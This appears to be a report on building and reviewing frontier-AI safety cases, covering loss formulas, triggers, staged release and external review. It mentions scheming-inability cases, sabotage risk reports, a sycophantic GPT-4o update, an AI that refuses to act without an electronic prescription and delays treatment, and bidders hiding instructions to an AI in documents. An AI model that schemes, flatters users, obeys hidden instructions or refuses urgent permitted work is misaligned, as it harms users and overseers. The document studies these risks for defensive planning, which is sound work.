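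Losses can serve as a signpost if the trigger is low enough. If the staged release loses a steady $2,000 a day, an alarm at $900,000 leaves 50 days to respond before losses reach the $1 million limit. But if the share of affected sessions starts at one in 1,000 and doubles every day, total losses reach $254,000 after seven days, $510,000 after eight and more than $1 million after nine. A developer that needs a full day to stop the failure therefore has to act by the end of the seventh day, when losses are about a quarter of the limit.

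Some responses also work for problems with many different causes. For example, Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations after the website incidents it reported in October 2026. A developer could plan a step like that in advance.

### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

The largest developers already use something like triggers. Mengesha credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers, backed by early-warning tests, named decision-makers and firm promises to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. That description best fits Google's current framework, which requires a team to write a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level. In planners' terms, the critical level is a tipping point and the early-warning result is the trigger. If the warning comes only weeks before a model reaches that level, the developer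 may not have time to build anything new.

Developers have sometimes acted before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model required them. OpenAI did much the same in February 2026, when it treated a new model as High in cyber capability. Acting early is a good rule when a signpost is noisy. Only about seven months later, OpenAI released its first model at the next level, Critical. A safeguard that took six months to build would have been ready by then only if work had started within about a month of the February decision.

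Developers have also changed what a threshold requires. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its "affirmative case" with regular Risk Reports. A safety case that had relied on the old commitment would then have lost that support. The new reports may still be better in some respects, because they appear whether or not a model crosses a threshold.

Some conditions relax a commitment. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allowed for lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without such safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar provision. One argument for these provisions is that a company's restraint achieves less if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model. But they also mean that another company's behaviour can remove a safeguard on which the safety case relies. The reviewer should therefore treat the absence of such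 a release without safeguards as a load-bearing and very vulnerable assumption.

An event that falls between a company's hazard categories, like those Mengesha describes, may set off none of its triggers. Government rules often have no triggers at all. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, examined four official frameworks that include ways to adapt, including the European Union's AI Act, and found that none specifies what information would prompt a change. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency. Their reasoning also counts against relying only on numerical triggers, so a developer can add an open-ended one, such as allowing a named safety officer to start a reassessment for any reason, as long as the officer records it.

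### Keeping the safety case connected to the triggers

A trigger is of little use if nobody connects it to the argument it affects. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that links the claims in a safety case to measurements of the deployed model. The idea comes from autonomous vehicles, where the safety standard UL 4600 recommends tracking indicators of whether each claim still holds. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the system flags the affected claims, and people decide how to revise them. The paper demonstrates the system on a template for cyber capabilities.

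In the staged release, one claim might be that staff notice any failure within 31 days. If they take 40 days to find a planted failure, the software would mark that claim and every claim above it as unsupported. Monitoring results for the cyber template's claim C2.2 would also directly change the status of the argument.

Completeness is again the weak point, because the software can flag only claims that someone has linked to an indicator, and nobody can directly measure whether a list of hazards is complete. But the developer can link the completeness claim to the share of incidents that are of a new type. If that share rises above, say, 5%, the software would mark the claim as doubtful. Cârlan and colleagues stress that the original argument must still be sound, especially for the most severe risks.

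### Triggers that nobody enforces

A developer that reaches a trigger can always find reasons to wait. Mengesha gives several reasons companies avoid setting fixed triggers. Triggers limit managers' discretion, and vagueness helps companies deal with regulators and competitors. False alarms damage credibility and create pressure to loosen the rules. Live indicators need constant funding, and without it they become occasional check-ins. A company that slows down also bears the whole cost itself but shares the benefit with everyone.

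Mengesha's proposed registry of "if-then" plans partly addresses this. An independent panel with rotating members would set the scenarios. Plans would follow a standard, dated format so that others could see if a company quietly changed its own. A company could also post a bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to act on its own trigger. Companies with better plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power.

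A company that will lose money for ignoring a trigger has a reason to set the trigger so high that it never goes off. Mengesha's plan to score filings for quality would help if the panel could tell a safe trigger from a merely convenient one, but that is a difficult technical judgement. No such registry exists, so a developer that wants credit for its triggers today needs other evidence. It could give an outside body the measurements as they arrive, make the fallback automatic unless someone intervenes, and publish the results of drills.

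Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken with time, because the intervention may become less effective. Closing borders early in a pandemic may stop the disease, while closing them later, with much better data, may achieve nothing. A safety case should therefore state the date or value after which each response would no longer work. Otherwise even an honest committee can keep asking for one more test, because more information usually improves a decision, until it is too late to act.

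### Harm that leaves no time to switch

Pathways help only when there is time between the signal and the harm. They can't help with instant or irreversible harm, so developers have to limit such harm from the first day. For example, a developer might prevent the model from deleting records until a backup exists.

Releasing a model's weights removes most of the later actions. Once people have copies, the developer can't lower the spending cap, slow the traffic or shut the model down. Haasnoot and colleagues cite a principle from David Collingridge's 1980 work, that people who do not know a technology's side effects should keep their decisions correctable. A developer can follow this principle by first serving the model only through its own website and releasing the weights last. The website period may reveal failures while the developer can still stop them.

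After the release, the safety case has to hold without any further action by the developer. In the staged release, even a failure that matched the best estimates would cost $2,000 a day and exceed the $1 million limit after 500 days if nobody could stop it. If the failure affected 1% of sessions, it would exceed the limit after 50 days. Both figures are based on 100,000 sessions a day, a cap the developer could no longer enforce.

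## Choosing among the three methods

A small team with a few weeks to write a safety case probably can't apply all three methods well. Planners have occasionally run two of them on the same problem, which gives some evidence about how much the choice matters.

### Two methods on one climate problem

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, compared info-gap analysis with robust decision making, the RAND method that includes scenario discovery. They used both to evaluate paths for greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might change abruptly beyond some unknown threshold. A 2011 manuscript of the study, described in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, tested four strategies in 2,662 futures. It used a model of the climate and the economy in which a major Atlantic current system could collapse once carbon dioxide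 passed the threshold.

The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues found that the methods differ in the order of their steps and in how they treat gains, losses and imprecise probabilities. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both analyses used the same climate model, so an error in that model would have affected both.

Sniedovich asks why the study needed info-gap analysis. Four strategies in 2,662 futures give only 10,648 results, so the researchers could have checked every one instead of working outwards from an estimate. The same objection applies to the staged release, where a developer can check all 27 futures in a spreadsheet. Info-gap analysis is more useful when a factor has no defensible upper limit, because then there is no complete set of futures to check.

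Matrosov, Woods and Harou compared the same two methods in 2013 for water supply in the Thames basin. *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) reports that they reached a similar conclusion and explained in more detail how the methods complement each other. The results differed more when researchers compared either method with one that searches for an optimal plan. In another study by Matrosov, robust decision making and economic optimisation gave quite different results, and Roach and colleagues found substantial differences between info-gap analysis and robust optimisation.

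### Two methods on one river

Kwakkel and colleagues compared robust decision making with adaptive pathways on the Waas, a fictional stretch of river based on the Dutch Waal. They simulated 100 years of floods and considered 20 measures, from higher dikes to floating houses. They judged each plan by deaths, flood damage and cost.

To apply robust decision making, the researchers first simulated 5,000 futures with no new measures. Damage exceeded €50 billion in 972 of them. Scenario discovery identified two conditions, severe climate change and further urbanisation, that occurred together in 91% of those 972 futures (coverage). Of all the futures with both conditions, 90% had damage above €50 billion (density). The researchers then tested some measures, looked for the futures in which the best ones failed, and improved the plan.

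The boxes became less informative as the plan improved. In the second round, two boxes together captured 64% of the failures. In the third, a single box captured 41%, with a density of 54%. The researchers changed their definition of failure between rounds, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a developer that already has good safeguards should expect its remaining failures to be harder to summarise in a simple rule.

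The final plan raised the dikes to withstand a 1-in-500-year flood, and would raise them further to withstand a 1-in-1,000-year flood if a signpost indicated severe climate change. The signpost was the number of days with very low river flow, averaged over 30 years.

To find the pathways, an algorithm tested 1,000 sequences of measures, each in 200 futures, and kept 11. The two methods shared only one solution, raising the dikes to the 1-in-1,000 standard. But none of the 11 pathways beat the robust decision making plan on every criterion.

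The main difference was in the triggers. Each pathway moved to its next measure after a flood of a certain size, while the low-flow signpost could give a warning before any flood.

Kwakkel and colleagues suggest combining the methods. A planner can use scenario discovery to find signposts for the pathways, or design the pathways first and then search for futures in which they fail. They describe a box's defining conditions as a tipping point with several dimensions. For the staged release, one such tipping point is a failure that affects at least 1% of sessions, costs at least $20 in each and goes unnoticed for at least five days, and the developer could monitor all three quantities.

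None of these studies is a neutral test of which method leads to better decisions. Lempert helped develop robust decision making, and Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker developed adaptive pathways. Kwakkel and colleagues also compared only the written plans and how they produced them, because the river in their study was invented and they could not observe how the plans performed.

### Why measures of robustness disagree

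Two analysts can run the same simulation and disagree about which plan is more robust because they chose different methods. Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, found that such choices led to substantially different water plans for a region of North Carolina.

*Robustness Metrics*, by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, traces the disagreements to three choices the analyst makes. The first is what to record in each future, which can be the loss, the regret (how much worse the plan did than the best alternative in that future) or whether the plan met its limit. The second is which futures to count, such as all of them or only the worst. The third is how to combine the results into one figure.

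Suppose a developer must choose between spot checks by staff and an automatic filter. The losses below are invented.

| | Spot checks | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a familiar fault | $0.8 million | $0.1 million |
| Loss from an unfamiliar fault | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Loss from a coordinated attack | $6 million | $5.5 million |
| Worst loss | $6 million | $5.5 million |
| Largest regret | $0.7 million | $0.9 million |
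| Futures within a $1 million limit | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Futures within a $500,000 limit | None | 1 of 3 |

The filter has the better worst case, a result that depends entirely on the attack. Spot checks have the smaller maximum regret because the filter performs poorly against the unfamiliar fault. The attack adds little regret to either plan, since both do badly in it. A satisficing measure, which counts the futures in which a plan is good enough, favours spot checks if the limit is $1 million and the filter if it is $500,000.

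Regret also depends on which alternatives the developer includes. If the developer adds the option of not releasing the model, which causes no loss in any of these futures, each plan's regret equals its loss. The filter then has the smaller maximum regret, although neither plan has changed. A developer that leaves this option out can make a dangerous release appear to have little regret.

A satisficing measure suits a safety case best, but a plan can't support the claim just by meeting the limit in more futures than another plan. Both plans exceed the limit in the attack, so the developer has to prevent that kind of attack or exclude it from the claim. Herman and colleagues also recommend a satisficing measure, with several requirements that the people affected have helped to set. The developer should choose both the measure and the loss limit before seeing the results.

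### Four situations, depending on the evidence

All three methods need some evidence about the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four situations by whether a system exists and whether anyone can observe and test it in time to inform the decision. The table shows how the three methods apply in each situation.

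| Situation | AI example | Scenario discovery | Info-gap analysis | Adaptive pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system exists and can be fully tested | Software that caps payments | Adds little to testing | Adds little to testing | Adds little to testing |
| It exists but can't be fully tested | A model in staged release | Useful, with ranges from actual use | Useful, with estimates from actual use | Useful, with live signposts |
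| It doesn't exist yet but is of a known kind | The next model in a family | Useful if harm would develop in the same way | Risky, since estimates come from the old model | Can be planned, but not yet monitored |
| It has no precedent | A superintelligent system | No credible simulation | No credible estimate | No tested signpost |

If engineers can fully test a system, they can compare its behaviour directly with what the safety case requires. Otherwise, their results apply only to the conditions they tried, and they need a theory to cover the rest. The three methods are most useful when full testing isn't possible, because the developer can keep replacing guesses with measurements. For example, after a month of staged release, it would know how long its staff take to find planted failures.

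For a system that doesn't exist yet, evidence comes from earlier systems, tests of components and established theory. Barrett and colleagues point out that licensing authorities routinely make high-stakes decisions on such evidence. But AI developers have much weaker theories to rely on than most engineers do. The jump in exploitation skill from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would have invalidated an info-gap analysis that started from the older model's results.

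For a system without precedent, only analogies, historical comparisons and theoretical arguments remain. Barrett and colleagues use artificial superintelligence as their example. Reviewers can examine the reasoning but can't check it against experience. Someone could simulate such a system a million times, but the results would only reflect the assumptions built into the simulation.

One release can involve several of these situations. A payment cap may be fully testable while the model behind it is not, and the safety case may also cover a successor that nobody has trained yet. A team should therefore classify each claim separately.

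Developers can also change their situation. Barrett and colleagues recommend gradual deployment as a way to gather real evidence about an untested system. They also describe a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The company's system counts as a known kind only because its engineers put additional controls around the agent. Gradual deployment is a good approach if the first step can't cause irreversible harm. If it can, the developer needs evidence that the step is safe before taking it.

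### What the team has to work with

A team with a usable simulation should usually start with scenario discovery, because the results can help it choose which safeguards to add. The method requires someone who can write and run the simulation, and people who know how the system fails and can challenge the ranges. Computing time depends on the number of runs and how long each one takes. Kwakkel and colleagues used 70,000 runs to test 14 plans with robust decision making, and 200,000 to search for pathways. At one minute per run, a single processor would need about 49 days for the first and 139 for the second. The staged-release formula is so simple that either number of runs would take very little time.

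If the team has a defensible best estimate but can't justify the ends of its ranges, info-gap analysis is the better choice. It also probably takes the least work of the three, since a short formula and a spreadsheet may be enough. The main skill it requires is judging how quickly each error could grow. If the estimate is only a guess, the result will look more precise than it is, and the team's time would be better spent collecting incident records.

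Adaptive pathways work only if the developer can reverse the decision and has enough time to respond between the first reliable signal and serious harm. Designing the pathways can take little work, because planners can do it through discussion without a computer search. Most of the work probably comes after release, when staff have to watch the signposts and keep the fallback working for as long as the model runs. The team also needs a manager with the authority to cut traffic.

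Even a plan that can adapt gives up some performance to be cautious. Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared fixed and adaptive plans for a town that pollutes a lake. The adaptive plans were more robust, but robustness still meant worse results in the individual futures that the planners used as reference points. Similarly, a developer that prepares for unlikely failures will probably offer a slower or less useful service on an ordinary day.

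A team with all four advantages can combine the methods. It could find the dangerous conditions with scenario discovery, prepare responses to them with pathways, and use info-gap analysis for any factor that has no credible upper limit. If time is short, using one method carefully is better than using all three superficially.

### When a simple restriction is better

Suppose a developer wants to let a model manage hospital records. Nobody has incident data or a realistic simulation of what could go wrong. A deleted record might be impossible to recover, and a patient could suffer harm within minutes. None of the three methods suits this case well, so the developer would do better to give the model read-only access, a restriction that a reviewer can test directly.

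A restriction can also make some estimates unnecessary. In the staged release, software could block all payments once they total $900,000 and let them resume only after staff have checked for failures. Payment losses between checks would then stay below the $1 million limit, whatever share of sessions a failure affects and however long it lasts. Like the cap on each session, this restriction doesn't cover losses from bad advice, and if a check misses a continuing failure, payment losses can build up again.

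It could also be expensive for users. With 100,000 sessions a day and a daily check, $900,000 allows an average of $9 in payments per session, including legitimate payments. With weekly checks, the average falls to about $1.29. More frequent checks would allow more payments but require more staff.

Some evidence from environmental planning suggests that precaution need not lead to a very different decision from a detailed analysis. McPhail and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Lempert and Collins in which the precautionary principle, robust decision making and the usual approach of choosing the option with the best average result all gave similar results. In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) found that more robust climate strategies cut emissions more in the near term. Both studies concerned thresholds that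 are dangerous to cross, which makes caution more attractive than it would be for a fault that a developer can easily fix.

The best argument against a simple restriction is that it can block a lot of useful work to prevent a harm that may never occur. The restriction can also become permanent if nobody has said what would justify lifting it. The hospital developer could let the model suggest changes while staff decide whether to make them, and record how often the suggestions are wrong. Once the hospital has shown that it can restore any record from a backup, the developer could let the model make minor changes itself.

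## Assembling the argument and comparing it with a listed-hazard template

Goemans and colleagues call doubt about whether a safety analysis is complete "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases. They ask whether several sources of inadequate evidence could be adequate when combined. None of the three planning methods would justify the staged release by itself, but together with a hazard list they can support a limited claim about the release.

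### The claims for the staged release

The top claim could read:

For 90 days after release, no single failure of this version of the model will cost people outside the company more than $1 million through payments the model makes. The claim covers up to 100,000 sessions a day on the developer's own website.

Restricting the claim to payments lets the developer use software to limit each session to $20. It is a large concession, though, because it leaves out injuries, losses from bad advice, and harm that people do with information or code they take away. The developer needs separate arguments for those.

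With that cap in place, the loss formula reduces to one condition. The loss stays within $1 million as long as:

Share of sessions affected × days the failure runs ≤ 0.5

A failure that occurs in 10% of sessions can therefore continue for five days, and one that occurs in every session can continue for half a day. Four claims support the top claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Side-claim | Strongest defeater |
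|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim: losses stay within $1 million | The four claims below | No payment costs the user more than its own amount | A $15 payment commits a user to a contract worth thousands |
| Known hazards: each listed hazard stays within the limit | A specific test for each hazard, from lists that two teams wrote separately | The tests resemble real use | Two listed hazards combine |
| Excluded conditions: no failure affects more than 10% of sessions, costs more than $20 in any session or runs for more than two days | Simulated failures, tests of the cap, gradual updates, planted failures | The simulations included every condition that could break the limit | An attack reaches every session at once |
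| Margin: the limit holds even if the affected share and the time to notice are both 50% above those restrictions | An info-gap calculation | The cap and the one-day stopping time hold | The cap fails |
| Replacement: if staff become slower to notice failures, the developer can cut traffic in time | Regular planted failures, timed drills | Staff notice real failures as quickly as planted ones | Managers delay the cut |

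In an ordinary template, the claim about known hazards would need a second claim that the list is complete. Here the other three claims deal with unlisted hazards, so the list only has to be right about its own entries. Combined hazards are still a problem, as in Mengesha's example of a cyberattack that disrupts a laboratory's biosafety procedures. In their safety case for a fictional robotics company, Barrett and colleagues assign a scenario with several causes to the branch for its dominant cause, but they have not tested this rule on mixed cases. The staged release needs a similar rule for, say, a thief who uses stolen accounts to exploit a double-payment bug.

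The excluded conditions keep the worst loss to $400,000, but the evidence that staff notice failures within a day may be weak. If the developer plants one failure a week, it will have only about a dozen results after 90 days. Even if staff find all 12 in time, they could still be late for up to 22% of similar failures, at 95% confidence. To bring that figure below 5%, they would have to find 59 in a row in time. The developer could run enough tests by planting two failures a day for a month in a small trial before release.

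The margin needs a different starting point from the one used earlier. The restrictions already allow for errors up to 10% of sessions and one day, so counting from the best estimates would credit the developer twice for the same protection. Starting from the edges of the restrictions, the condition is:

200,000 × (1 + *h*) × (2 + *h*) ≤ 1,000,000

This gives *h* = 0.79. A failure could affect 17.9% of sessions and go unnoticed for 43 hours before the loss reached the limit. The developer had required a margin of at least 0.5, so the claim passes, though 0.79 is far below the earlier figure of 14.6.

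The margin also allows for late detection. A failure in 10% of sessions takes five days to reach the limit, so staff could notice it three days late and still have a day to stop it. If staff start taking longer than a day to find planted failures, halving the traffic would extend those five days to ten.

The top claim covers only one version of the model, so it would normally stop applying after an update. Barrett and colleagues work around this by restricting their coding agent after any change to the model, its scaffolding or its permissions. The agent may propose code but cannot add it to the product until the company has repeated its checks. In the staged release, the developer could similarly restrict an updated model to suggesting payments, which people would confirm, until retesting is complete.

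### What replaces the "novel attacks" branch

The cyber template's claim C2.2, that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, relies on monitoring (E2.1), a revision protocol (E2.2) and an emergency protocol (E2.3). The developer keeps all three pieces of evidence but uses them only for claims that they can support.

Monitoring now has to meet a time limit, and planted failures test whether it does. The revision protocol gains specific triggers, each linked to the claim it reopens. The emergency protocol gains a one-day deadline and a drill to show that staff can meet it. The template has no counterpart to the spending cap or the margin, which are the most important additions because they limit how much can be lost before anyone notices a problem.

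They also partly address defeater D2.1, that harm may come faster than the developer can respond. If traffic is spread evenly over the day, even a failure in every session would take 12 hours to cost $1 million. To address D2.2, the incentive not to shut the model down, the developer can make the traffic cut automatic unless a named manager cancels it and records why.

C2.2 covers only cyberattacks, but the new claims about conditions, margin and replacement apply to a payment failure of any origin, so they belong beside the whole cyber template. C2.1, the claim about conventional attacks, stays in the template as part of the hazard list.

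However, they replace only part of C2.2. A user could get the model to write code for a new kind of attack and then run that code against a hospital. The cap would do nothing because the model makes no payment, and shutting the model down wouldn't stop the attack. For attacks like this, the developer still has only its tests for known attacks and its monitoring. The new structure is no stronger here than the old one, though its top claim does explicitly exclude such attacks. Whoever approves the release should see that exclusion listed as a remaining doubt.

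### How the designs compare

The cost entries in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has published the cost of a safety case built this way.

| | Listed-hazard template | Scenario discovery | Info-gap analysis | Adaptive pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the author must still list | Threats, attackers and targets | Uncertain factors and their ranges | Best estimates and how fast each error grows | Assumptions, signals and responses |
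| What counts as evidence | Test results for each threat | Simulated failures and tests of the restrictions | The size of error the plan tolerates | Measurements from use, and timed drills |
| What refutes it | A harmful route that no test covers | A loss above the limit outside the excluded conditions | A realistic error larger than the margin | An assumption that fails before the response is ready |
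| Decision it supports | Whether safeguards against a known threat are good enough | Which restrictions to impose | Which release leaves more room for error | When to change the deployment |
| Cost | High, and much of it recurs with each model | High at first if a simulation must be built | Low | Low to design, but continuing for as long as the model runs |
| Ease of review | Easy to follow, but hard to check for gaps | Hard without the code | Easy arithmetic, but hard to judge the error growth | Fairly easy if the developer records every trigger and drill |

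Pathways may take more work to design than the table suggests. Mengesha expects that developers will have to invest substantially in mapping scenarios and finding credible signposts before they can set useful triggers.

The table's first row shows that every design still depends on a list, and each of these lists can be incomplete. Scenario discovery replaces the list of threats with a list of uncertain factors. Info-gap analysis needs an estimate and a measure of error for each factor it varies. Adaptive pathways need a list of assumptions and the signals that would show those assumptions are failing.

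Listing quantities instead of threats can still help. A model might make a wrong payment for countless reasons, but the staged-release formula has only five quantities, and a reviewer can go through them in an afternoon and look for kinds of loss they leave out. But a mistake in the shorter list does more damage. A developer that forgets one threat may still have sound arguments about the others, while one that forgets that losses can continue after shutdown may underestimate the loss from many threats at once.

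### One formula under three claims

The claims about conditions, margin and replacement all use the same formula. A reviewer can test how much these claims share by supposing one element is wrong and marking every claim that would then fail.

If the formula is wrong, all three claims fail, because it also determines when the developer must cut traffic. They also fail if the cap stops working. A failure that costs $200 per session, affects 10% of sessions and runs for two days would cost $4 million in total. All three claims also depend on planted failures to show how quickly staff notice problems. The claim about known hazards doesn't use the formula, but if the red team that wrote the hazard list also designs the planted failures, the same blind spots affect all four claims.

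Because the three methods share a formula, agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, even if all three claims would have to be wrong before the release was in danger. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But if half of each claim's 10% comes from a possible error in the shared formula, the chance is about 5%, which is 50 times higher.

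Barrett and colleagues found the same difficulty in their robotics example. They argue that four properties of the company's code checks are enough to catch harmful code, but only if no two can fail for the same reason. They list this condition as an open defeater of high severity. They also note that DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness use the same kind of stand-in task, so one flaw in that kind of task could undermine both results.

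Their safety case also contains a type of independence that the three methods lack. It sets the acceptable chance of unacceptable harm at one in 10,000 over three months, allows half of that for human malice, and divides the rest equally between scheming and mistakes. These shares can be added up because each harmful scenario belongs to only one branch. The three planning methods all describe the same losses, so a developer can't give each one a share of the limit. (Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no derivation for the one-in-10,000 figure.)

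Dividing work between teams can make shared errors harder to see. Feakins and colleagues object to proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case" because the stages of development affect one another. Similarly, if one team writes the simulation and another sets the triggers, someone should read both and look for shared assumptions.

The staged-release formula doesn't need to be exactly true. Barrett and colleagues borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is untrue but close enough to show how something works. They examined four candidates in DeepMind's scheming argument and found that none qualified. The staged-release formula is probably close enough for a billing error that continues for days. It is less suitable for a sudden attack because it assumes even traffic. If half of a day's sessions arrive between 6 and 10 in the evening,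 a failure in all of them would cost $1 million in four hours, rather than the 12 hours it would take with even traffic.

The best remedy is a safeguard that works even if the formula is wrong, such as the $900,000 block on total payments. An outside team should design the planted failures, and engineers should test the $20 cap more thoroughly than anything else. In the robotics example, a checking tool that the AI agent helped build doesn't count towards the required variety of tools. A developer should apply the same rule if its model helped write both the simulation and the monitoring software.

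### Why the hazard list stays

The top claim would not have helped with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because the problem did not involve payments or a breached spending cap. A specific test for sycophancy probably would have helped. Engineers still need named hazards to test for and fix.

A broad claim can also hide the fact that nobody looked for hazards. A developer could write down the $1 million limit, put numbers into the formula and report a comfortable margin without asking any experts what might go wrong. Feakins and colleagues say that a safety case should follow from risk management, which normally starts by identifying hazards. Barrett and colleagues were surprised that DeepMind's argument did not begin with a list of the routes to harm, which is where safety engineers usually start.

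Barrett and colleagues warn against "pathological coherence", in which an argument fits together only because its writers left out awkward facts. They ask whether a safety case becomes coherent only by narrowing the boundary of the system. The question applies to the staged release, because its top claim excludes injuries, bad advice and anything users take away. Each exclusion needs its own hazard tests or a restriction that prevents the harm, because otherwise the safety case just omits the hardest problems.

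Still, some hazards can't be listed. One company framework that Stelling and colleagues rated tracks a capability only if someone can measure it and identify a plausible way for it to cause severe harm. An unforeseen hazard meets neither condition. Lists also go out of date within familiar areas. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a model that can take in much more text at once, which may help it learn new tasks from its instructions and so change a risk the developer had already assessed.

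If the hazard tests conflict with the broad claim, the tests should usually take precedence. Suppose a test shows that stolen accounts could cost users $3 million, but the simulation shows a large margin. The test result suggests that the simulation has missed something, so the margin is no reason to discount the test.

### Two other recent designs

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York, 2025) keeps the hazard list and calls for explicit evidence that the list is complete. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The framework connects an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk to arguments about the whole system and the AI model inside it.

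The system argument makes separate claims that the system is safe within its defined operating context and outside it. Under these claims, the developer identifies hazardous scenarios and sets safety requirements for each. A marker on the diagram links the list of scenarios to a separate confidence argument, which explains how people generated, reviewed and updated the list, so a reviewer doesn't have to search for an unstated claim that the list is complete.

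Habli and colleagues also show how studying ordinary work can reveal hazards. In intensive care, the official procedure requires a written prescription before a nurse gives a drug, but in an emergency the doctor may write it afterwards. An AI system that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription could follow the rules and still delay urgent treatment. A red team looking for attacks might easily miss this hazard.

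The design is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. For a drone, engineers can define normal flight and have a monitor switch to simpler software when the AI component performs badly. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that developers of general-purpose models rarely specify an intended context, so it is unclear what would count as outside it. They adapt the four kinds of argument from Clymer and colleagues for these models, applying them to one capability at a time. This approach also depends on a complete list, in this case of capabilities, and needs its own confidence argument.

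Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take almost the opposite view in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, where they consider it infeasible to list every hazard before an AI system operates. They want a safety case's credibility to depend on how well it adapts. Their "discovery-driven" pattern, a reusable outline, starts with enforced restrictions. For each newly discovered hazard, it adds an explanation, a fix, and a measurement showing that the remaining risk is below a threshold. They also suggest claims that hold only while a system stays within tested limits and that require it to stop or hand over to a person if it goes outside those limits.

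This is more realistic about general-purpose models, but the pattern mostly describes what to do after somebody has found a hazard and doesn't limit the harm done before then. It also still depends on completeness, because Lee and colleagues require evidence that the evaluations have complete coverage. The developer can't know that without some list of what the evaluations should cover.

The case study uses a pattern that compares a new system with the old one, so it doesn't test the discovery-driven pattern. In the new system, GPT-4o replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts. In 200 synthetic cases, scores were inconsistent 2.8% of the time with one human and one AI reviewer, compared with 3.0% for two humans. This is reasonable evidence about consistency but little evidence about unforeseen hazards. For example, if a bidder hid instructions to the AI in its documents,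 a test on synthetic bids without such instructions would not reveal the problem.

Lee and colleagues also reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments and found that at most 10% linked their claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment. The staged release's claim about replacement would need that link.

A developer could use the confidence argument from Habli and colleagues to support its hazard list, and the discovery-driven pattern from Lee and colleagues to update the list after release. Neither gives a figure for how much an undiscovered hazard could cost before it is added to the list. The $1 million claim does, but only for payments and only while the cap works.

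## Reviewing the finished case

An outside reviewer may have a few weeks to review a safety case that took months to write. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* advises reviewers to begin by asking which decision the case supports. DeepMind's published case left this unclear. For the staged release, the decision is whether to let it run for 90 days.

### Six checks, in order

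The reviewer should first check whether the developer set the loss limit before the analysis, by asking for a dated copy of the limit and comparing it with the date of the first simulation. In the standard process that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* follows, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it identifies or analyses any risks. Often the developer will not have set a numerical limit at all. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues rated scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

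Next, the reviewer should list the uncertain factors and a range for each before reading the developer's list, and find out who chose the developer's factors and ranges. Comparing the case with earlier versions can also reveal missing assumptions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR noticed that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 lacked an assumption stated in the previous year's report, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale with possibly weaker safeguards. If that assumption were false, one of the report's eight arguments would be much weaker.

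The third check is whether the conclusion survives a different model structure. The staged release requires a margin of at least 0.5 and reports 0.79, but that figure assumes that a failure affects the same share of sessions for as long as it runs. If the share doubles every day, the loss stays within $1 million only if:

(1 + *h*) × (3 + 4*h*) ≤ 5

This gives *h* = 0.25, so the release fails its own requirement. Lowering the cap on each session from $20 to $13 would bring the margin back to just over 0.5.

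The reviewer should then ask for records of every drill, with separate times for noticing a failure and stopping it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The access had been open for several weeks when Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, and the company then contained the problem within 90 minutes. A drill that begins by announcing the failure would measure only the response time and miss the delay in noticing.

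Somebody also needs the authority to start the prepared action. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final say or a veto at most companies, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. A reviewer can ask who may cut traffic and who their deputy is, then call the deputy on a Sunday to check that they can be reached outside working hours.

Finally, the case needs an expiry date, and the review has to arrive before then. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and assessed the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier, so a 90-day safety case starting on 15 July would have expired before the review appeared.

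### Back-testing on a documented incident

In a back-test, the reviewer checks whether the rest of the plan would have contained a known hazard if the developer had not listed it. The reviewer removes the hazard from the analysis, along with any test or safeguard the developer added because of it, and restores the ranges and estimates the developer used before the incident. The reviewer then replays the incident against the loss limit, the margin and the triggers.

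Anthropic's contractor platforms make a good test. The Next Web reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag intended for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not include the platforms as a source of risk, so the hazard was missing from the real analysis as well.

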